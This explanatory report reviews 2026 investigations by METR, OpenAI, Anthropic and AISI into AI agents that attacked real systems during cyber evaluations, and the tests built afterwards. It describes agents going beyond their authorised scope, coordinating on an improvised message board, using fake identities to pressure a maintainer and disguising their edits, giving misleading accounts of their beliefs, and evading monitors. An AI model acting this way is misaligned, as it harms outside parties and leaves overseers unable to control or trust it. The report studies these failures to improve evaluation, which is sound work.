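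METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent's instructions allowed it to exploit only one specified flaw in its assigned target. Most of the attacking agents were trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

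Some of the other 500 agents (42%) had probably stopped running before they could join or decline, since the message board began on July 8 and the main attack on July 11. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, which leaves at most 53 that did not. The other 450 or so non-participants were outside this group, and METR's figures do not show how many of them learned of the attack.

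METR describes only a few cases of restraint. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and took no part in it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third probably took part in the break-in but vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, because it considered this manipulation of a real person.

No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. An agent that declines a forbidden route may therefore still do nothing to stop other agents from taking it.

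Many agents that joined the attack knew it was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. However, the search for agents that recognised the limit covered only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, which is enough to show that agents often recognised it but not to estimate how many did.

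METR's findings about the agents' reasoning are also provisional because AI reviewers did most of the reading. These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught several errors in their work and found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. It could not rule out that their reports were misleading, so the findings may omit some cases of restraint or deception.

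OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how easily an agent's restraint can come under pressure. An agent seeking to run code on Hugging Face's systems recognised that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. A grader who saw only the pause would have recorded that the agent noticed the route and declined to use it.

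Some of the 700 agents went ahead partly because others had, so their decisions were not independent. The high participation rate is strong evidence about agents in a group of this kind, but not about how often one agent working alone would attack an outside company.

Task difficulty mattered too. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. Participation in the board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. A test with easy tasks or short runs could therefore miss the behaviour, because agents would have less reason to look for another route and less time to find one.

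### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the break-in, OpenAI turned some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a honeypot test. It placed a second flag in the systems around each task, outside the assigned target. Reaching this flag took about as much skill as an easier ExploitGym task. The agent could keep working on a task it would almost certainly fail, or attack an easier target that was out of scope.

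OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Three weeks later, the company published results from a slightly revised version of the test and included a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Model | Tried the forbidden targets | Succeeded | Solved the assigned task legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|
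| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 53.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 9.9% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

Counting attempts separately from successes helps distinguish propensity from skill. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the forbidden targets about three times as often as Luna but succeeded more than five times as often. When Sol tried, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 50% for Luna. A test that recorded only successful attacks would have missed half of the runs in which Luna tried to break the limits.

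The test also put the models under pressure, because an agent that stayed within scope almost always failed. Astra's record is therefore more impressive than zero violations on tasks it could easily solve. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, although Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. The result is some evidence that the effect of that training carried over to a new situation.

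The 56% figure does not describe how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves for customers. In preliminary experiments with a test of this kind, OpenAI found that its production coding software and system prompt could cut the rate of such attacks to less than 1% of the baseline. That would reduce a rate of 56% to less than 0.6%. A rate of zero also depends on the test conditions, and OpenAI cautions that its test covers only two planted services during unusually hard tasks.

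### How much a zero rules out

Even under fixed conditions, the absence of any observed use is stronger evidence when there are more runs, and the arithmetic is the same as for repeated failures at a task. If an agent never uses the forbidden path in 100 independent runs, an evaluator can rule out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. At 3%, the agent would use the path about 300 times in 10,000 runs.

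This limit applies to the overall use rate. The limit on how often the agent would use a route it has noticed depends on the number of runs in which it noticed one. The table shows this for the same invented sample.

| Runs in which the agent noticed the route | Uses | Highest compatible rate of use after noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

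The result is weaker still if the grader misses some uses of the forbidden path. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit in the top row rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

OpenAI has not published the number of runs in its honeypot test, but it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in the test. If that is a simple share of runs, there were at least 400, since one case in a smaller number would round to more than 0.2%. If none of 400 independent runs used the forbidden path, that would rule out use rates above about 0.7%.

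However, repeated runs on the same task are unlikely to be fully independent. If the 400 runs covered only 20 tasks, and every run on a given task turned out the same way, they would contain no more information than 20 runs, and the limit would be 14%. The true limit is probably between these extremes, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it without knowing how many tasks the company used and how often it repeated each one.

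OpenAI has also not published how often Astra noticed the planted services, but it does describe some of the models' reasoning about how the test worked. Astra's was mostly about whether the assigned task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol's also covered how the honeypot was built. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

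Astra may therefore have explored its surroundings less, in which case many of its runs could belong under "not noticed". It may also have seen the services and chosen not to use them, without mentioning them. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it didn't see the services.

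The difference matters for predicting what the agent would do when a forbidden route is in plain view. It hardly affects the safety of that test, since an agent that never looks beyond its assigned target does no harm there.

### Making sure the agent sees the limit

One solution is to design the test so that the agent almost always finds the forbidden route. OpenAI did this in a test that gave agents an ordinary browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where messages encouraged improper actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke unwanted behaviour, and separately scored whether agents found the board, communicated on it and obeyed its messages. It also ran the test on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models from the same generation as Astra.

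| Model | Found the board | Tried to communicate | Took the unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 96% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 96% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | At least 96% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns include only runs in which the agent found the board, so Luna's zeros exclude the 24% of runs in which it missed the board. In the test where Astra scored zero, it found the board in nearly every run and communicated on it in about a quarter, so failure to notice the board cannot explain its restraint.

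GPT-6 Sol's results show the risk of relying on a single test. The model did not attempt the forbidden targets in the ExploitGym honeypot, but it took the unauthorised action in 11% of the runs in which it found the message board. The two tests involve different temptations, and finding the board does not prove that an agent recognised the messages as improper.

Another design starts each run just after the agent has met a barrier, so the agent has always received the warning. In one test, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe, and the agent fails if it retries something similar or looks for a way around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on a revised version, while Astra never failed. When the barrier was an access error or a content restriction in the agent's environment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra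 in 19%. Most of these cases had low stakes and none was a hacking task, but they show that Astra sometimes notices a limit and ignores it.

AISI tested Astra under conditions closer to the original incident, giving it difficult simulated cyber tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out.

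In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered the scope in its written reasoning but often went out of scope anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its choices.

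The large drop suggests that most of the attacks depended on the gap in the instructions. An agent that assumes anything not forbidden is allowed can follow explicit rules but break those it has to infer. OpenAI's honeypot test also relied partly on the agent to infer the limit, and Astra respected it. Astra's result of zero in that test was still a poor predictor of what it would do when the unstated limit concerned the internet.

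## Rerunning the moment an agent stopped

An agent that sees a forbidden route and doesn't take it might take it if it faced the same moment again. Anthropic met this problem in 2026, after one of its models entered an outside company's system during a test, recognised that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic first described the stop as an encouraging sign, but when it reran the moment many times, the model rarely stopped.

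### One stop among four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without permission. All four happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic had also set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

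The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real.

| Model | Reaction to the signs | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | The session timed out |
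| Internal research model | Decided the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company | The model stopped by itself |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise, with a few brief doubts | The model used up its token budget |

The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target had shut down automatically partway through the task, so the model searched elsewhere and eventually got into another organisation's system. More than 450 actions after the break-in began, it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

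In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic contrasted this stop with the behavior of the two older models. It wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but that it would need more testing to be confident.

That caution was justified, because one stop is weak evidence of how often a model stops. At 95% confidence, it rules out only rates below 5%, since a model with such a rate would have less than a 5% chance of stopping in a single run. The stop did show that the model could recognise a real target and act on that recognition, but not how often it would do so.

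The same caution applies to harmful actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a bad action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, because researchers investigating such actions have mostly found benign explanations.

### Changing the evidence before a rerun

Researchers can narrow the range by resampling, which means restarting a model many times from one point in a recorded run. They can also edit the transcript first to find out which evidence the decision depended on. When Anthropic reran several actions in a row, another Claude model simulated the replies of real computer systems. An AI grader then judged whether the rerun model had backed off.

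Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to 10 actions.

| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's name or other details looked fake | 0% |
| The model's reasoning began with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| The model's reasoning began with a neutral statement | 14% |
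| The model's reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | 100% |

The agent's stop rate in the unedited reruns is almost at the bottom of the range consistent with the one original stop. Anthropic concludes that the original stop may have been lucky.

The 100% figure is only partly reassuring. The model reliably backed off once its reasoning contained the conclusion that the target was real, but the researchers had written that conclusion for it. In the original run, the model had to reach it alone. Adding a neutral statement also raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so part of the effect may come from adding any text to the model's reasoning. This makes 14% a fairer baseline for the 100% figure than 5.5%.

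The fall from 5.5% to 0% is less certain, and how much less depends on the number of reruns. A share that rounds to 5.5% requires at least 55 reruns. If there were 55 in each condition, the model backed off in three unedited reruns. Even if the edits had no effect, all three stops would be in the unedited set about 12% of the time. If the model instead backed off in 11 of 200 unedited reruns, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

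Anthropic reran the period in which the research model had tested whether the internet was real, and in 75% of reruns the model repeated its mistake of concluding that the internet was simulated. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets. But in every rerun it continued the task by looking for another target that might be simulated, which could have led to the same error again.

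### Other models at the same moments

Anthropic also gave the research model's transcript to eight other Claude models and had them continue from the point where the original stopped. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of reruns and Mythos 5 in less than 1%. The other six, including the recent Opus 5, never did.

Opus 5's behaviour depended heavily on when it took over. When it replaced Mythos 5 just before Mythos 5 committed to its attack, Opus 5 declined the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time. But when Opus 5 took over at the point where the research model first began attacking neighbouring systems, it almost always went ahead. A tester who chose only one of these moments could have concluded that Opus 5 was either entirely restrained or not restrained at all.

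In these comparisons, each newer model had to continue work that another model had started. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat the results as reliable estimates of how often Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 would get into the same situation. They are more useful for showing how much the rate depends on the moment chosen.

### Whether a rare stop eventually happens

The 5.5% rate covers a window of only 10 actions, but an agent may take hundreds more. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each window, its chance of stopping at least once in 20 windows would be:

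1 − (1 − 0.055)^20 = 68%

Anthropic raises this possibility itself. It adds that the model could continue indefinitely if its decisions are largely correlated, and says it doesn't know which of the two is more likely. The table compares three assumptions that all give 5.5% in the first window.

| Assumption | Stopped within 1 window | Within 20 windows | Within 100 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each window has an independent 5.5% chance | 5.5% | 68% | Over 99% |
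| Half of the reruns have an 11% chance per window, and the rest never stop | 5.5% | 45% | 50% |
| A rerun that doesn't stop in the first window never stops | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The middle row describes a model that settles early into one of two interpretations. In half of the reruns it could still conclude that the target is real, and in the other half it never will. Reruns of 10 actions cannot distinguish between these cases because they cover only the first window.

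Even at the rate in the first row, the model would go through about 17 windows on average, or roughly 170 actions, before the window in which it stopped. It could do a good deal of harm in that time, and a score that recorded only whether it eventually stopped would miss that harm.

### Reminders that fade

Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5 give some reason to doubt that the windows are independent. The researchers inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope, then varied the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful action.

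| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder helped at every distance, but it lost more than half of its effect within three turns. Anthropic saw this pattern in both the research model and Opus 4.7, and suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. If the effect of seeing a real company's name fades in the same way, the research model's chance of stopping would fall after the first window, and 68% would be too high. New evidence could raise the chance again.

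The kind of information also affected whether Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack. When the researchers made the internet look more real just before it committed to the attack, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original plan only when a line in the system's output plainly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

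Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, so further proof made almost no difference. It took some action against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that was reading without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's restraint depended on whether it had permission, while the research model's depended on whether it thought the target was real, so a test that varied only one of these would have misjudged one of the models.

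Anthropic has since changed its advice to outside testers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to include the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The incident prompts had instead made a false statement about internet access. An instruction would have remained valid despite the configuration mistake. However, the results for Mythos 5 suggest that one instruction at the start of a run lasting many hours may not be enough.

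### A permitted way to quit

An agent may also continue because it has no accepted way to stop. Anthropic reran the research model with new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model quit in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its original target was down. When rerun from the later point where it had debated whether the internet was real, it quit within 10 turns in 40% of reruns.

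The 40% is far above the 5.5% from the original stopping point, but the two rates come from different moments in the run and measure different things. Quitting ends the whole task, while backing off may only mean leaving one target alone. Still, the result suggests that much of the model's persistence came from having an impossible task and no way to quit, and that the easiest time to stop was before the attack began.

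The early version of Opus 4.6 had the same problem in a real run. It accidentally made its target unreachable, realised that it could no longer solve the task, and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside system. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. The attempts are good evidence that it was willing to abandon the task, but not that it would respect the limits if it had to continue. It never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission to attack.

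Training can make quitting more or less likely. In some of Anthropic's training tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, but it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

### Stated intentions and conduct

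Asking a model what it would do takes much less compute than rerunning its decisions. Anthropic interrupted the research model's transcript at various points and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said it would not in 225 of 300 answers (75%). After 210 of those 225 answers, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

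These answers do not necessarily contradict the conduct. A model that believes its target is simulated can promise not to attack a real one and continue the attack without breaking that promise. But the promise gives little protection if the model keeps deciding that its targets are not real. The evaluator has to test how well the model judges whether a target is real, as well as the rule it states.

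Anthropic looked for signs of insincerity with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It found consistent signs of rationalising in 10 of the 210 answers, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is weak evidence that the model was insincere, because the tool sometimes produces false explanations and the share of answers with these signs is small.

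The evidence against Mythos 5 is stronger. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or reduced its plans in only 7%. Its successive answers contradicted each other, so they could not all have been honest reports of its beliefs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations of a separate incident at AISI, the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

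Opus 4.7 also changed its answer when questioned. In 75% of its initial answers, it said it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that its actions were not allowed. It could recognize this when asked, but it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

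A model's stated beliefs can mislead a monitor too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. If the model had never recognised the company, the run might have looked like an ordinary exercise.

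### Why Anthropic revised its July explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. By August 31, it was also describing two alignment problems: reasoning that favoured the conclusion the model wanted, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The full assessment on September 9 confirmed both.

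The main reason for the change was that the July account relied on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic now says that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but should not have drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It later compared Mythos 5's reasoning with the judgement of fresh copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence separately. The fresh copies classed 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised it as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions.

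Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The fresh copies had not spent hours on a fictional exercise, and nobody had told them that they had no internet access. An agent given that assurance by a trusted source has reason to read ambiguous signs differently. But the assurance does not explain why Mythos 5 continued when the researchers made it hard to dismiss the possibility that the internet was real, or why the rate at which it admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when it was told that its answer was private.

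The reruns also weakened the July comparison between older and newer models. The one model that had originally stopped usually kept going in the reruns, and Mythos 5, which was about equally capable, behaved worst. However, Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environment had been sealed, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done.

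### Starting the whole situation again

Rerunning a model from the middle of a transcript biases the result, because the model inherits everything that came before, including its own harmful actions, and may continue partly for that reason. The made-up replies may also differ from what a real system would have returned. To test the models from a fresh start, Anthropic built simulations in which an AI auditor creates the environment and responds to each action.

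The first simulation was a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going out of scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The second simulation consisted of tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The third was a simplified version of the Hugging Face break-in.

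| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 in the first two simulations. In the capture-the-flag task, though, their rates were higher than that of Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. The results therefore show a clear improvement over Mythos 5 but don't establish a steady improvement from one generation to the next. Anthropic warns against using them to rank models precisely.

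The zeros in the last column are hard to interpret alone, as was Astra's zero in OpenAI's honeypot test. For comparison, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. So the test could evidently detect a model willing to attack, although it might miss one that was willing only under other conditions.

The absolute rates probably overstate what would happen in a fixed environment, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users give models an impossible task with unclear limits. The biggest problem is that every model that caused severe harm in the capture-the-flag task had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. A model that acts harmfully only when it thinks nothing is at stake could do so far more often in a simulation than in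 reality. But the incidents show that it isn't safe to assume real-world rates would be lower, because Mythos 5 mistakenly held the same belief on the real internet.

Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card suggesting that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

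### How far to trust the reruns

Anthropic says it generally trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That preference is debatable here, since the models' own accounts misled the company in July. Reruns have the advantage of recording what the model does.

The reruns are most reliable for comparing conditions. The same AI grader judged the edited and unedited reruns, so a consistent error in its standards would affect both and could hardly turn a small difference into the gap between 5.5% and 100%. The 5.5% figure is less certain, because a stricter or more lenient grader might have produced a different one. It also describes one moment in one run, so it doesn't show how often the model would get into such a situation or how often it would stop elsewhere.

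An outside group could check these results by repeating the reruns. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents. In September, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and could interview employees, who were free to share confidential information.

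METR's list of updates contained no report on this investigation as of November 23. The list may be incomplete, since it includes METR's Senate testimony on the Hugging Face break-in but not the report of its investigation at OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, does not cover the September assessment because it relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. The 5.5% figure therefore still depends on Anthropic's own reruns and grader.

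## Whether a capable model that declines is safe

If a model stopped in one run but in only 5.5% of reruns, it has not shown much restraint. But a model that declined every time would still be able to attack, and people disagree about how much that matters.

Some argue that a capable model is safe enough to deploy if it reliably declines harmful work and other safeguards catch its mistakes. Sceptics reply that the model still has the ability and can use it when somebody misuses the model, alters its weights (the numbers that training produces) or puts it in a new situation. Others think safety should be judged for each deployment rather than for the model alone, because the risk also depends on the users, the tools the model can access and the protections in place.

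In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities that way. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. They conclude that a developer needs unusually strong evidence of safety before deploying such a model.

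### Inability, safeguards and alignment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at AISI helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024), which covers the simplest kind, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the cyber abilities needed to do serious harm. Evaluators first describe how the model could cause harm, then choose tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of each scenario. They decide how to run the tasks and what tools to supply, and finally show that the model fails them.

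If developers can show that a model is incapable of harmful hacking, its willingness to hack hardly matters. Counting refusals as failures can undermine this argument, however, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Developers who cannot show inability have to argue that safeguards or the model's alignment make it safe.

| Basis of the argument | What the developer has to show | What could undermine it |
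|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the harmful work | Hidden ability, better tools or further training |
| Safeguards | Attackers cannot get the model's help in practice | A failure of several protections at once, or theft of the weights |
| Alignment | The model will not attack on its own initiative | Conduct that differs outside the tests |

OpenAI can no longer argue from inability for GPT-6 Astra, so its case for releasing the model depends on the other two arguments.

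### Astra's rating and its release

OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber ability, and released the model two days later. These decisions are compatible because the threshold measures what a model can do, which doesn't by itself determine whether the model is safe to release.

| Question | Main evidence | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Astra carry out the attacks? | Benchmarks and expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system | Yes, so it is Critical |
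| Could malicious users get that help from the product? | Refusal tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, limits on access | The remaining risk is low enough |
| Would Astra attack without being asked? | Tests of whether it respects limits, backed by monitoring | The remaining risk is low enough |

The benchmark results in OpenAI's announcement are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for defenders, not its default configuration. That is appropriate for a capability rating. Outside testing supports the finding of a large increase in ability. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither model solved any in the hardest group.

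Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get past a model's refusals. This does not justify lowering the rating, which covers only what the model can do. But the rating matters when interpreting the refusal rate, because a more capable model could do more harm each time it fails to refuse.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% in the same tests, but the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of adversarial prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so lower scores for those models are to be expected. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training Astra, which reduces the chance that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

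The remaining 8.5% could matter a good deal to someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting harmful help, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's filters. If the filters caught 99% of the requests that got past Astra's refusals, the chance per attempt would fall to 0.085%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be less than 2%. But if the same requests tended to get past both the model and the filters, the chance per attempt could be much closer to 8.5%. Evaluators therefore have to attack all the layers together, as OpenAI says it did with internal and external testers. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to detect an attacker and close the account.

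The evidence about Astra's own conduct is less consistent. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra used a service's secret credential without asking, and in another it changed a safeguard that restricted which code could go into production. Astra's rate of 0.063% is low, but a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

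AISI's tests suggest the opposite. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 did in simulated hacking exercises. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Järviniemi and colleagues later reported that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise 32% of the time, compared with 7% for Sol. The comparable AISI figure for Astra in OpenAI's system card was 12%, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the details of the test.

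Astra correctly stated in 89% of the runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was at stake. Even so, OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol is well supported only for some situations. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's honeypot test and in ordinary coding work, but worse in AISI's simulations, where the task was difficult and its limits were unclear.

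OpenAI's final safeguard is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to do so. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without Astra's reasoning. The monitor is therefore more likely to catch an attack on another company than subtle sabotage or deliberate underperformance in a test.

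OpenAI's argument about misuse is the stronger part of its case, because misuse would require several protections to fail together and the company can correct them after release. Its argument about unprompted attacks depends more on evaluations that Astra may have recognised as tests.

### Mythos 5 without its filters

An incident at AISI in July 2026 showed how a capable model can become a threat without a malicious user. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters were off. According to AISI, the models took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs.

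| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. However, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

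The misconfigured prompts, which implied that no permitted solution existed, contributed to this behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs with these prompts. The prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI also saw unauthorised behaviour in some runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a real person, and AISI had removed the filters but left the model's safety training in place. The incident therefore supports the sceptics' concern about changed situations. But AISI notes that the model configurations it tested were not commercially available.

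Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During the long task, Mythos 5 relied on a summary of its own work, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, the model correctly said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every observed run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

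A model's good answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence that it is aligned. All of the six other models in this experiment except Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

### Better training or awareness of the test

On October 23, 2026, AISI and Anthropic both published studies of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why runs stopped short of an attack.

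| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
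| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

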